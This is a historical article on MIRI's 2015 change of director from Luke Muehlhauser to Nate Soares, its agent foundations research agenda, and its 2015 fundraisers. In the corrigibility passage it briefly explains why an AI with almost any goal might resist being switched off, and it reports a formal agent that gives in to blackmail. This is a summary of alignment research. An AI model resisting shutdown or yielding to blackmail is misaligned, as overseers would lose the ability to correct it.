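# MIRI's 2015 change of leader and its growth into a mathematics research staff, 2014–2017

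## What MIRI was before 2015

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make very capable AI systems do what people intend, a problem that researchers now call AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a twenty-year-old writer on artificial intelligence, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in January 2013. The founders meant to build an AI themselves, and the institute's first stated purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for a machine whose goals are good for people.

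In its first twelve years, the institute worked mostly on building a movement. From 2006 it held the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference on the future of technology, and in 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well, where many of the institute's recruits first heard of it. "For 12 years we've largely focused on movement-building," its executive director told supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

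### Muehlhauser and the 2012 critique

That director was Luke Muehlhauser. He came as an intern in 2011 and, as he recounted in a *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, became a researcher at the end of the summer. By the end of the year he was running the institute. He had never managed anything. He later wrote that his method was to read what experts advise, consult people who had already solved the problem, and do as they said. When he telephoned the institute's official advisors, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

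Six months into his tenure, an outsider publicly criticized the institute. Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people kept asking to review the Singularity Institute. In a long LessWrong essay in May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute and wrote that withholding money from it would probably do more for its mission than donating.

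Part of the essay is about the idea of Friendly AI. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from switching on such a system above 90%, even if the institute that designed it believed its safety argument airtight and a hundred of the best-qualified people alive had checked it. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought the institute had ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides what to do with it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Nearly all existing software can work out an answer without acting on it, so he saw no reason to assume that a very capable AI could not. He also doubted that theory written so early would fit the machines people eventually built, and compared some of it to designing Facebook before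 the Internet was in use.

Commenters on the essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, disputed the second point in particular, and the argument continued for years. One of them argued that a person who follows directions too complicated to understand has more or less let the tool act. The other half of the essay matters more for MIRI's history as an organization. In it, Karnofsky asked whether the group was worth betting on. He found few impressive endorsements and no clear measures by which the staff had agreed to let others judge them. They seemed to believe in their own superior rationality without much to show for it. They looked to have published little per head, and they seemed to spend much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its whole budget was $541,080.

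He also rejected the argument that the stakes are so high that even an infinitesimal chance of success justifies a donation. Leading figures at the institute rejected it too, but Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met had relied on it.

Muehlhauser read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or ones that the institute had never answered in clear writing. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization, and that the people he had hoped would run it instead had not succeeded either.

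It is hard to say how much the essay changed, because much of the repair came before it. Three or four people were already checking the bank accounts regularly. The institute had published a strategic plan in August 2011 and had begun to issue monthly updates, and Karnofsky credited the new leadership with an interest in transparency. He also knew that the institute was about to spin off its rationality training. The essay did leave a list of mistakes that the staff agreed were mistakes. Three years later, when someone asked Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, about MIRI's biggest errors, he still pointed to it. Muehlhauser had tried to teach him, among other things, to attack the biggest constraint first and to trust his own models less than the advice of people who had done something similar.

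### Mathematics before outreach

At the end of 2012, Singularity University, a separate organization, bought the Summit. The rationality training went to a new nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Of its three former activities, MIRI kept only research (MIRI, 2013, *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*). Muehlhauser's team spent the winter planning, with advice from more than twenty outsiders, and decided what kind of research to do.

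They doubted that more outreach would achieve much, because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge had begun to speak publicly about the same risks, with university prestige that MIRI could not match. They similarly set aside explanatory writing because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was finishing a book on the subject. They still valued strategic research (how AI might develop, and which interventions would help), but very few people could do it well, so money could not easily buy more of it.

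That left Friendly AI theory, which MIRI divided into philosophy problems and math problems. A philosophy problem, such as how to work out what humans would value on reflection, is one that nobody yet knows how to state precisely. A math problem can be stated precisely, so a mathematician can take an interest in it without sharing any of MIRI's beliefs about the future. MIRI's only evidence for this was one anecdote, in which Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, read and commented on a draft result within hours of the staff posting it on the blog.

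The choice partly addressed Karnofsky's complaint about feedback, since other people can check a proof. It left his doubt about relevance unresolved, because a theorem can be correct and still have no bearing on the machines people end up building.

### The workshops and the first two hires

MIRI began with workshops that brought a few mathematicians together to work on an open problem, usually one that Yudkowsky had formulated. The first, in November 2012, had four participants and produced a new probabilistic logic. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, and the new logic offered a way around this by using probabilities instead of true and false. The second workshop, in April 2013, had twelve participants. MIRI planned for later workshops to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each.

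The workshops were also experiments in how to do this kind of research. MIRI was short of money for salaries, but the reason it gave for not hiring yet was that it did not know what sort of researcher or arrangement produced results. Small workshops with varying people and formats could test that more cheaply than hiring could. Muehlhauser and two colleagues organized the workshops, and the staff kept varying them. The one planned for May 2014 admitted only people who had attended before, so that no time would be spent bringing newcomers up to speed. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* records that in October 2013 Yudkowsky described the larger plan to Karnofsky as getting together people who could map the theoretical problems, and finding the money to pay them.

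By its own count in *2013 in Review*, MIRI produced about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined, which suggests that it had produced little before then.

MIRI (2014) announced several new team members on 13 March 2014. Benya Fallenstein (Benja in the early posts) had attended four workshops and contributed to several new results. Soares was a much newer arrival. While working at Google, he studied most of the courses on MIRI's recommended list in time for the December 2013 workshop, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. Two others joined part-time, one to write up open problems and one to study forecasting. Muehlhauser told a gathering of supporters, "March 2014, MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team." Including Yudkowsky, the team had three people.

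### The agent foundations agenda

Over the following year the three wrote down what they were trying to solve. MIRI released the result as a set of papers around the turn of 2015 and later called the plan the agent foundations agenda. Soares liked to explain its starting point by saying that, even with unlimited computing power, he could not write a program that reliably pursued the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Nobody had worked out, even in principle, what such a program should compute. The agenda was therefore to develop mathematical models of good reasoning and decision-making in an idealized agent before trying to build one.

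*Logical uncertainty* is the first of its main problems. Ordinary probability theory covers uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain. A distant digit of pi is different: mathematics has already settled it, and the reasoner simply has not had time to work it out. What odds should it give? In his review of MIRI's year, Malo Bourgon (2016), by then its chief operating officer, described two requirements. The odds should respect known logical relations, so if a program prints a single digit, then

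P(it prints 3) + P(it prints 7) ≤ 1,

even for someone who cannot run the program. They should also respect observed patterns. Anyone who has seen enough digits of pi should come to expect as many 8s as 3s, although no one has proved that the two occur equally often.

*Decision theory* studies what an agent should do when its choice is linked to other agents' predictions of it. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both cooperate. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and one of them searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies of this program will cooperate, even though each may seem to be stuck waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem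 of the logician Martin Löb, who showed that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Here P is "the two copies cooperate". If P is provable, each copy finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. The system can follow that reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Against a program that always betrays, no proof of cooperation exists, so the searching program betrays it too. The example leaves open the general question that Soares thought most important here: how an agent should evaluate "what would happen if I did otherwise" when its own code already determines what it will do.

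Löb's theorem makes it hard for a system to trust its successor, a problem that MIRI calls *Vingean reflection*. Suppose an AI wants to write an improved version of itself. It cannot predict everything the new version will do, since it would then not need the new version, so it has to rely on a general principle, something like "whatever my successor proves safe is safe". If the successor reasons from the same axioms, that principle has the form "if P is provable, then P is true" for every claim P about safety. By Löb's theorem, the first system could then prove all such claims, including false ones. It could avoid this by trusting only successors that reason from weaker axioms, but that is a poor plan for self-improvement. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar found a partial solution, an endless chain of systems in which each trusts the next, on the condition that none can postpone a task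 forever by passing it to its successor.

The last of the four, *corrigibility*, is a system's willingness to let people correct it. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop its makers from switching it off, because it would do worse at that goal if they did. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a formal agent that is indifferent to the switch because it expects to score equally well whether or not it is switched off. Fallenstein then found a case in which that agent gives in to blackmail. Progress was slow, and a year later Bourgon acknowledged that the problem might be less tractable than MIRI had thought.

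When people asked how MIRI could tell good theory from bad with no advanced AI to test it on, Soares pointed to the blackmail result. He said that a proof that an idea does not work is about as concrete as feedback gets. That seems right, but such feedback is about the models, and it is harder to tell whether the models resemble anything engineers will build. Soares compared this to asking Andrey Kolmogorov, while he was still formalizing probability, how likely his theory was to be useful. Kolmogorov would have had to finish defining "likely" before he could answer. Soares also listed ways the work could turn out not to matter. For example, people might build a safe AI without understanding why it is safe, though he thought this too unlikely to rely on. He did not deny that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring advanced AI closer, but he wrote that he would rather have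 ten years and solid foundations than twenty years of makeshift methods with some patches at the end.

### Why interest rose in 2014 and 2015

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. It explained in one place why machines much more intelligent than people might be dangerous and what people could do about it. Until then, newcomers had to piece the argument together from blog posts, scattered papers and conversation. Muehlhauser had told supporters in March that the book would be by far the most comprehensive treatment of the problem, and that MIRI would help promote it. The 2013 bet that Oxford could make the public case better than MIRI looks sound in hindsight.

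In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. MIRI had compiled its agenda with this meeting in mind, and Soares wrote six papers for it, some as lead author. The conference produced an open letter and an accompanying document on research priorities, which cites the agenda extensively, as Soares (2015) was pleased to report in *Introductions*. The institute later made grants for AI safety research with money from Elon Musk.

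Soares and Bourgon both credit the book and the conference with the change in MIRI's prospects. As MIRI officers, they predictably also credit its own earlier work. The citations are a matter of record, and they put the work of a three-person team in front of academic and industry researchers who had mostly had no reason to read it. When Soares succeeded Muehlhauser in June 2015, it was unclear how long this attention would last. He told questioners that his expectations for the next five years ranged from "well that was a nice fad while it lasted" to billions of dollars flowing into the field.

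## The handover from Muehlhauser to Soares

MIRI announced the change of director on 6 May 2015. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that he had accepted a research position at GiveWell and that Soares would take over when he left. Both men started their new jobs on 1 June. Before then, Muehlhauser planned to tell Soares everything he thought he had learned about running a research institute.

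### Muehlhauser's reasons and his new job

Muehlhauser wrote that he was leaving because he had a passion for research. When the board asked him to run the institute in 2011, he was reluctant to give up his research post but agreed because he wanted to do what best served the mission. By 2015 he thought that MIRI had a solid foundation and that its research had gained momentum. He said he would continue to support the institute with money and advice, and repeated this in his last message to supporters, the *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015).

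People rarely mention a quarrel in a farewell letter, so Muehlhauser's letter alone is weak evidence. His next few years are better evidence, because he spent them as a researcher, mostly on subjects very different from MIRI's.

Muehlhauser named GiveWell as his new employer, which is a little misleading because his work was for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking project that later became MIRI's largest institutional funder. The project began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). In 2015 it was still part of GiveWell, which paid its costs. Good Ventures later recommended a grant of $2,453,548 to GiveWell to cover the project's last eight months there, including staff pay. Open Philanthropy's plans for 2016 still listed becoming a separate organization "with its own employees" as a goal.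 In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) wrote that the separation took a bit longer than he and his colleagues had hoped. It took effect on 1 June 2017, and GiveWell transferred staff to the new organization. Muehlhauser had by then worked for Open Philanthropy for exactly two years, presumably on GiveWell's payroll.

Muehlhauser went to work for Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky was MIRI's best-known critic. In 2012, Karnofsky had advised against donating to the institute.

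According to *Luke Muehlhauser*, his staff profile at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he was first a research analyst and then a senior research analyst, investigating the social sciences, global catastrophic risks, animal consciousness and forecasting. AI was a major priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Its plans for that year had Daniel Dewey working on AI full-time, Nick Beckstead giving it significant time, and unnamed colleagues contributing less. If Muehlhauser worked on AI at all that year, he was probably one of those colleagues. He later returned to the subject as a funder, and in August 2026 he was managing director for AI governance and international policy, in charge of the organization's grantmaking in that area.

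### Why the board chose Soares

The board supported Soares unanimously, and Muehlhauser called him "our top choice for many reasons". He cited Soares's commitment to the mission, technical ability, work ethic, ability to learn new skills quickly, ease with other people, clear communication, grasp of large strategic questions and "other aspects of executive capability".

Most of that list describes a good researcher, and the board had watched Soares work as one for a year. He had come to MIRI from Google through the December 2013 workshop. When Muehlhauser introduced him as a new employee the following March, he mentioned Soares's writing as one way he could contribute. By his own count, Soares then wrote a dozen papers in about a year, half of them as the main author. He also put together a study guide for people who wanted to enter the field, went to the Puerto Rico conference and five others,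 and spoke at three of them.

Soares had much less management experience. He had led a school-level robotics team, managed two volunteer theatres, presided over an entrepreneurs' club and co-founded "a startup or two". He told supporters that this was his first professional leadership role and that he would rely on the board, MIRI's advisers and Muehlhauser. The board had taken a similar risk in 2011, when it appointed Muehlhauser, a new researcher who had never managed anyone. That appointment had turned out well, which may have made it easier to appoint Soares.

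When Soares became leader, MIRI's research team shrank from four people to three. It had consisted of Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares until March 2015, when Patrick LaVictoire joined as the first of that year's four hires. Muehlhauser acknowledged the problem in the announcement, writing that MIRI's need for both researchers and executives would "only grow" as he left and Soares changed roles, and he invited both to apply.

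Soares told questioners in June that MIRI was short of talent more than of money, so the board had taken its new director from the group it could least easily replace. Hiring an experienced manager from outside would have left the research team intact. But the director's main task that summer was to recruit mathematicians and win over academics, and an outsider would have needed a researcher's help in many of those conversations. Soares had written much of the research agenda, so he could explain it and judge whether an applicant was likely to make progress on it. That seems to be a good reason for choosing him, although the argument does not appear in those terms in the announcement.

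Soares also continued to do some research as director. He took part in a workshop on decision theory in his second week in the role. During 2015 he worked on the same subject with Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, and he later co-wrote "Logical Induction", MIRI's 2016 paper on logical uncertainty. Malo Bourgon nevertheless described the directorship as a non-research role and left Soares out when he counted the research team at the end of the year.

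### What Soares said he would change

Soares introduced himself to supporters just before he started, after several weeks of conversations with Muehlhauser. He said that growing the research team would be one of his top priorities, and that Jessica Taylor had already accepted a full-time research post starting in August. In the LessWrong copy of the message, he added that he hoped to keep that community's support as MIRI moved "towards the mainstream". One reader replied that Muehlhauser had always seemed hard to replace, but that he stopped worrying once he saw who was taking over. Another asked MIRI to learn something about teaching, so that interested people could understand its work.

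On 11 June Soares spent three hours answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. When one of them asked what he would do differently, he said he expected to think more about global coordination and about academics interested in the problem, and much less about particular pieces of mathematics. He thought the biggest shift for MIRI would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He said that Muehlhauser would probably have gone the same way after hiring a few more researchers, and that a year earlier Muehlhauser had not had the opportunities Soares had now.

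MIRI had found it hard to publish, partly because journals had rejected several of its papers over what Soares called the "weird AI motivation". He expected this to become less of a problem as the subject gained respectability. MIRI also had only three researchers to run workshops, assess possible recruits, attend conferences, do new research, write it up and get it published. Soares therefore put hiring first and writing second, and warned that MIRI would publish about as many papers in 2015 as in 2014, with more and better ones from 2016. He also wanted an office manager to take on much of the daily work. He hoped to find someone soon who could follow the technical work but would spend most of their time on outreach and on helping other researchers.

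One of Muehlhauser's management lessons for Soares was to keep systematizing, automating and outsourcing the busywork, which fits this picture of an overstretched staff. Soares said of the lessons as a whole that "it remains to be seen whether I actually learned them".

MIRI's academic contacts grew during 2015. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman became research advisers, and MIRI helped organize a conference on decision theory in Cambridge and a ten-week seminar on AI alignment at the University of California, Berkeley. In a second question session on the same forum in October 2016 (MIRI, 2016), MIRI's communications manager, Rob Bensinger, guessed that the staff spent about six hours on research for every hour of outreach. The outreach had shifted away from spreading the general idea that AI might be dangerous and toward talking to AI groups and preparing for joint research.

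Soares was less satisfied with how MIRI had explained itself. When someone at that session asked about the year's biggest mistake, he said that the staff had probably spent too much time writing up results and proposals, and could have written less and faster. This was a noticeable change from June 2015, when he had thought of writing capacity as a bottleneck, but the two complaints are compatible because a small team that writes slowly will feel both. His other candidate was that he had explained MIRI's research badly to Open Philanthropy. He thought he had overestimated how many concepts the two sides shared, which had wasted a lot of time, but he was not entirely sure of this diagnosis. If he was right, he had trouble communicating with a very important audience, even though the board had praised him for communicating clearly.

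### Who ran the daily work

Most of the people who ran MIRI's office stayed, so Soares did not have to learn how to run it from nothing. The most important of them was Bourgon, an engineer who had joined MIRI in early 2012, shortly after finishing a master's degree at the University of Guelph in Ontario. Only Yudkowsky had been there longer. In March 2016 MIRI made Bourgon chief operating officer and second-in-command. His previous title, program management analyst, had described little of his work.

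In his announcement, Soares described how the institute had worked under Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser had provided the vision and the planning, and Bourgon had been largely responsible for carrying them out. Bourgon had coordinated the first research workshops and set up MIRI's process for finding recruits. He had worked out how to handle immigration, which let MIRI hire Fallenstein and others from overseas. He and Alex Vermeer, a friend from Guelph who also worked at MIRI, had put together nearly every system and piece of software the staff used. He had also planned MIRI's part in SV Gives, a 24-hour fundraising event in 2014. It brought in $171,575 in donations and prizes, at least $61,330 of it from outside the usual donors.

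This makes the board's choice in 2015 look less risky than Soares's record as a manager would suggest. The person who got things done stayed when MIRI replaced the person who set its direction, so MIRI could manage with a director who was still learning. Much of the credit for the orderly handover therefore belongs to people whose jobs did not change. Soares's account is generous, since he was announcing a promotion, but he gives specific examples.

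As chief operating officer, Bourgon supervised the operations staff, planned events, and managed the finances and internal systems. He also helped Soares with strategy and had begun to represent MIRI in meetings with philanthropic organizations, government agencies and companies working on AI. Soares said the promotion would free up more of his own time for strategy, recruiting, fundraising and research. Ten months into the job, he apparently still hoped to recover some of the research time he had given up.

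The new arrangement started slowly. At the October 2016 session, Bourgon said his biggest mistake of the year was not delegating enough after the promotion. Several operations projects had stalled waiting for him, and some fell months behind. He gave the example of MIRI's review of 2015, which he finished much later than he wanted. He still considered operations solid and did not expect to need many more people there even if the research team grew a lot.

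### How smoothly it went

Bourgon also gave MIRI's verdict on the handover in that late review. "The transition went smoothly", he wrote, and he took this as a sign of the organization's robustness. He was in a good position to know, but he was also judging his own work, and by then he was Soares's second-in-command.

The events of 2015 mostly support him. MIRI hired four researchers that year, moved to larger offices and found the office manager Soares had wanted. Its summer fundraiser was its most successful yet. But interest in AI safety was rising quickly, and MIRI might have done well under almost any competent director. These results are therefore stronger evidence that the handover did no serious damage than that it was handled especially well. The investor Peter Thiel, a large donor, stopped giving in 2015. Bourgon, who reports this, gives no reason, and there is no sign that it was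 connected to the new director.

In MIRI's *2014 in review*, Muehlhauser promised a post about the next strategic plan within a couple of months. MIRI had published a mid-year plan in 2014, but in 2015 it instead described several strategies and made the choice depend on how much its summer fundraiser brought in. Bourgon explains that the staff knew they could grow faster but could not tell how much faster. This is plausible, since a single plan would have been out of date as soon as the money arrived. The change of director in June is another obvious reason to put off a long-term plan, and both reasons may well have contributed.

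Comments from outside MIRI are friendly and short. Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, congratulated both men on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and praised Muehlhauser's leadership. She was writing about people she called friends, five days after the announcement and before Soares had started. Timelines Wiki's chronology credits Muehlhauser with significantly turning MIRI around, which explains why a reader might have worried about losing him but gives little information about the month he left.

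This evidence supports a modest version of Bourgon's claim. The staff kept working, donors generally kept giving, and nobody seems to have disputed the succession in public. Soares and Bourgon later described difficulties with delegating and with explaining the research, which came from the first year and a half of the new management. People make mistakes of this kind while learning a job, and these would have been hard to see in the summer of 2015.

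### The new titles of 2023

Soares remained executive director for eight years. In February 2023 MIRI began a trial in which Bourgon led the organization, and in June it made the change official. Bourgon became chief executive officer, Soares became president, and Vermeer took over Bourgon's old post as chief operating officer. MIRI dropped the title of executive director because it prefers to reserve it for members of its board of directors, and Bourgon, unlike Soares, was not on the board.

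MIRI said that the new titles were partly meant to reflect "long-standing realities". For many years Soares had concentrated on strategy and research, while Bourgon had handled much of the day-to-day running. Soares had described a similar division of labour when he promoted Bourgon in 2016. The arrangement suggests that Soares never quite stopped being a researcher after the board made him director, since he gradually handed much of the management to Bourgon and kept the parts of the job closest to his old one.

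But the change gave Bourgon a good deal of authority over decisions and the organization's direction. Soares called it "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo", but he also wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths ahead. Public awareness of AI had since opened up new social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to take advantage of them. His remarks are about the years just before 2023, not the 2015 handover, when he was telling supporters how exciting the times were.

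Soares kept a central role in setting strategy and stayed on the board, and Yudkowsky became the board's chair. The three men disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each a separate budget to fund the work he favored.

MIRI's staff profile *Malo Bourgon* still listed Bourgon as chief executive in October 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Nate Soares* lists Soares as president in an entry from March 2026. The wiki is a weaker source, and its career table dates the start of his directorship to January 2015, five months too early.

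## The growth plan of summer 2015

In January 2015, shortly after the Puerto Rico conference, MIRI's leaders concluded that money for AI safety research would soon be easier to find, and they began preparing to grow. By July they could afford to start. The last payments for the Singularity Summit had arrived, the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb had made a large, unexpected donation at the end of 2013, and the Future of Life Institute had just awarded MIRI $299,310. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, the only remaining question was how quickly to grow.

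Soares put that question to the donors. On 17 July MIRI (2015) opened a six-week fundraiser with five targets, from $250,000 to $6 million, and described what it would do at each level. These descriptions replaced the strategic plan it had published the summer before. At least at the lower levels, they read like a budgeted hiring plan, since most of the money was for researchers.

### What each target would pay for

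With $250,000, MIRI would continue its workshops, papers and conference trips and hire one to three more researchers, a plan it called "continued growth". It wanted to be able to make offers to the best people from its summer workshops and from the Summer Fellows Program, a three-week course it was running that month with the Center for Applied Rationality.

At $500,000 the core research team would grow to about ten. MIRI would also hire one or two type theorists, specialists in a field between mathematics and computer science, and start a visiting scholar program. It would pay the summer salaries of visiting professors, who would work on problems that interested both sides. According to MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015), ten was about as large as the team could get in the near term without a major increase in recruiting.

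The third target, $1.5 million, would pay for that increase. MIRI had drawn its researchers from a small community of mathematicians and computer scientists who already followed its work. It would now make its job offers more competitive, seek specialists in particular areas of mathematics, and appoint a "research steward" who would spend much of their time recruiting top mathematicians around the world.

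If it raised $3 million, MIRI would work on its basic operations and experiment with how to organize a research team. It would also host specialized conferences, run programming tournaments about open problems, and begin saving for more than a year ahead. If it raised $6 million, it would become "a new MIRI", with a second research team taking a different approach to AI alignment. Soares invited readers to email him about plans beyond that.

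MIRI gave a number of researchers for only the first two targets. The extra million dollars between the second and the third came with a vaguer promise, that the team would grow "as fast as is sustainable". MIRI seems to have expected to run out of obvious candidates once the team reached about ten people, and that more money would then have to go into finding others.

### The arithmetic of ten researchers

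When the drive opened, MIRI had three research fellows. Taylor was due to start on 1 August and a fifth fellow on 1 September. MIRI had enough money to run a team of five for about a year, and it wanted to keep that twelve-month runway as it grew.

A twelve-month runway is a reserve equal to the next year's spending. To hire someone without shortening it, MIRI needed that person's first year of costs in the bank as well. Going from five researchers to ten meant five more people, so the second target implies

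$500,000 ÷ 5 = $100,000

per researcher per year. This is an estimate, and probably too high, because the same money was also supposed to cover the type theorists. Counting one or two of them brings the figure down to between $71,000 and $83,000, before any spending on visiting professors. The first target gives a much wider range, from $83,000 each for three new researchers to $250,000 for one.

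MIRI's 2016 budget offers a rough check. It set aside $700,000 for the wages and benefits of existing researchers, including contractors working elsewhere. That is at most about $117,000 for each of six research fellows, and less after subtracting the contractors' pay. An estimate somewhat below $100,000 therefore looks reasonable.

The $500,000 would pay for only one year of the larger team, though, so MIRI would have to raise the money again each year after that. Soares had warned supporters in June that if the team grew, MIRI would be "burning through money quite a bit faster than before".

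### The type theorists

Most programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text, and many reject a program that tries to multiply a name by seven. Type theory is the mathematical study of such systems. In some languages, including Agda, Coq and Lean, a type can be precise enough to express a mathematical statement, and a program of that type is a proof of the statement, so the computer checks the proof by checking the program's type.

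MIRI's project "type theory in type theory" aimed to define the type of Agda programs inside Agda itself. An Agda program that reasons about other Agda programs has to treat them as data and check their types. As far as MIRI knew, nobody had yet written such a definition, although there had been some promising first steps. MIRI wanted to use it to study Vingean reflection, the problem of how a system can trust a successor that reasons the way it does.

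With such tools, researchers could use actual code to study programs that reason about similar programs, instead of equations on whiteboards as they had so far. MIRI's practical example was a secure operating system with a component that verifies other software and could also verify that it was safe to replace itself with a more powerful verifier. MIRI hoped that type theorists outside the institute would find the tools useful too, and wanted closer contact with them because they know a lot about writing highly reliable programs.

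The donors reached the target, but a year later MIRI had not hired a type theorist. On the last day of the drive, MIRI (2015) announced that an intern, Jack Gallagher, had started to formalize some of its tools in type theory. MIRI advertised a full-time post in March 2016, in *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016). The new fellow's first task would be to implement a strongly typed language within itself. MIRI held a workshop on type theory that April. In the summer, Malo Bourgon reported that the post was still open and that MIRI would probably fill it after its next few core hires. Gallagher was meanwhile doing the work that MIRI had planned for one or two full-time specialists.

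It is unclear whether MIRI could not find the right person or did not look very hard. The skills are unusual, but Bourgon's remark about the order of hiring suggests that MIRI gave the post lower priority than hiring the core team.

MIRI also changed its visiting scholar program in 2016, holding a three-week colloquium series that brought in more than fifty researchers for shorter visits instead of inviting a few professors for a whole summer. This helped MIRI make contacts, which Soares wanted, but left less time to work with each visitor.

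### Why MIRI did not match donations

In previous summers MIRI had run matching fundraisers, in which some of its largest donors promised money on condition that other people gave too. A supporter who gave $100 could expect a large donor to add another $100. Matching is popular because it excites donors and the deadline gives them a reason to act.

GiveWell and Ben Kuhn, who wrote about effective altruism, had both questioned whether donation matching works. Matching can also be dishonest, because if the large donor would have given the money anyway, a small donor's $100 brings in only $100. MIRI acknowledged that most of its large donors were happy to give regardless of any match. It also thought that matching drew attention away from the work and toward the relations between large and small donors. Soares (2015) explained in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, the version of the appeal for the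 Effective Altruism Forum, that the people who would normally have provided the matching funds were giving directly to the fundraiser.

The targets showed donors what MIRI would do with more money. One forum reader said that this made it easier to think about the effect of a possible donation. But a donation's effect also depended on what everyone else gave. Someone who donated $300 in early August could not know which plan the money would support, because the total might stop at $400,000 or pass $500,000.

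Donors brought matching back anyway, on their own initiative. Soares also posted the appeal on LessWrong, as So8res (2015), in *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* A commenter there, DeevGrape, who had already given about $15,000, offered to match the next five donations of exactly $1,001. DeevGrape said this money would probably not have gone to MIRI soon without the match, and hoped this would satisfy the sceptics. Other donors took up all five offers. That winter a poker player known as Ferruell offered to match up to $50,000 in donations to MIRI through another charity.

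### What donors asked

Several people asked whether MIRI needed their money. In June one questioner suggested that Elon Musk's donation to the field had made small gifts less valuable. Soares replied that people underestimate small donors. He named four particularly generous supporters and said that ten people each giving as much as they did would bring in as much per year as the Thiel Foundation, then one of MIRI's large funders. He also expected it to be a while before MIRI could rely on grants and large donations alone.

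Another reader objected in the comments on *MIRI Fundraiser Why Now Matters* (2015) that MIRI had enough money to run and to grow, just not to grow even faster, "and you call that a need". The reader also asked why MIRI had not mentioned its share of Musk's money. Someone replying for MIRI accepted the summary, apart from the word "need", and explained that the main research grant from the Future of Life Institute was $250,000 spread over three years. Together with the Summit payments and the earlier large donations, that was enough for five researchers with a year's runway, but not for ten.

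In MIRI's post *Why Now Matters*, Soares argued for giving immediately. He wrote that he would very likely take $10 million that day over $20 million in five years, because very big funders might well enter the field by then and make money easier to find. He also argued that researchers had more influence while there was little agreement about how to work on AI alignment, so MIRI might miss the chance to shape the field if it waited until 2018 to grow.

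Preferring $10 million now to twice as much in five years means discounting future money by about 15% a year, which is a high rate. Soares was raising money at the time, so his enthusiasm for early donations is not surprising. He admitted that the public funding might not come, or might go to the wrong places. His argument is still reasonable, because an organization that expects more funding later and thinks the present matters more has two reasons to spend early.

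A donor who could not judge the research faced a dilemma. One commenter on the post had given $100 the week before and was considering giving more, but first wanted to see MIRI become more closely connected with mainstream AI researchers. The commenter noted that a donation would do less good by then.

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked what the second research team at the $6 million funding level would do. Soares answered that MIRI had several candidate projects and had not chosen one. One was Paul Christiano's idea of reducing the alignment problem to making reliable predictions about human behavior. Another was to pick projects that would excite AI or security professionals and so build stronger links with academia. Soares then asked which approaches Dai favored. Dai thought that artificial neural networks would probably be the first form of general AI, and he wanted a team to work on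 what happens when such a system becomes very powerful without quite sharing human values.

Given this exchange, the top target looks more like an invitation to a very rich donor than a plan. In June Soares had been unsure whether MIRI, after growing its first team, should start a second or grow the first faster, and he had left the decision to "future-Nate". MIRI did take up machine learning the next year, with a second research agenda, without waiting for a $6 million fundraiser.

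### What the two fundraisers raised

MIRI passed $250,000 with four weeks of the drive left, and $500,000 about a week before the end. The total was $543,373 on the morning of the last day, 31 August. The final count on LessWrong was $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400, which made the drive MIRI's largest fundraiser up to then. Bourgon's later review gives the total as $632,011. Gifts varied widely. On LessWrong, one person reported giving $25,000, with another $6,000 to come from an employer, and another gave $10. Muehlhauser gave $300. One supporter gave $540 specifically to help reach the type theory goal.

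The drive therefore paid for the second target with about $132,000 to spare, but it came nowhere near the $1.5 million for the third.

MIRI used the same format for a winter fundraiser that ended on 31 December. It asked for $150,000 to hold steady and $450,000 to be confident that it could sustain its new rate of growth, with further targets of $1 million and $6 million. It raised $328,148, which met only the first target. Bourgon considered both experiments successful. Both raised a lot of money, but interest in AI safety was rising so fast that nobody can say how much a matching drive would have raised.

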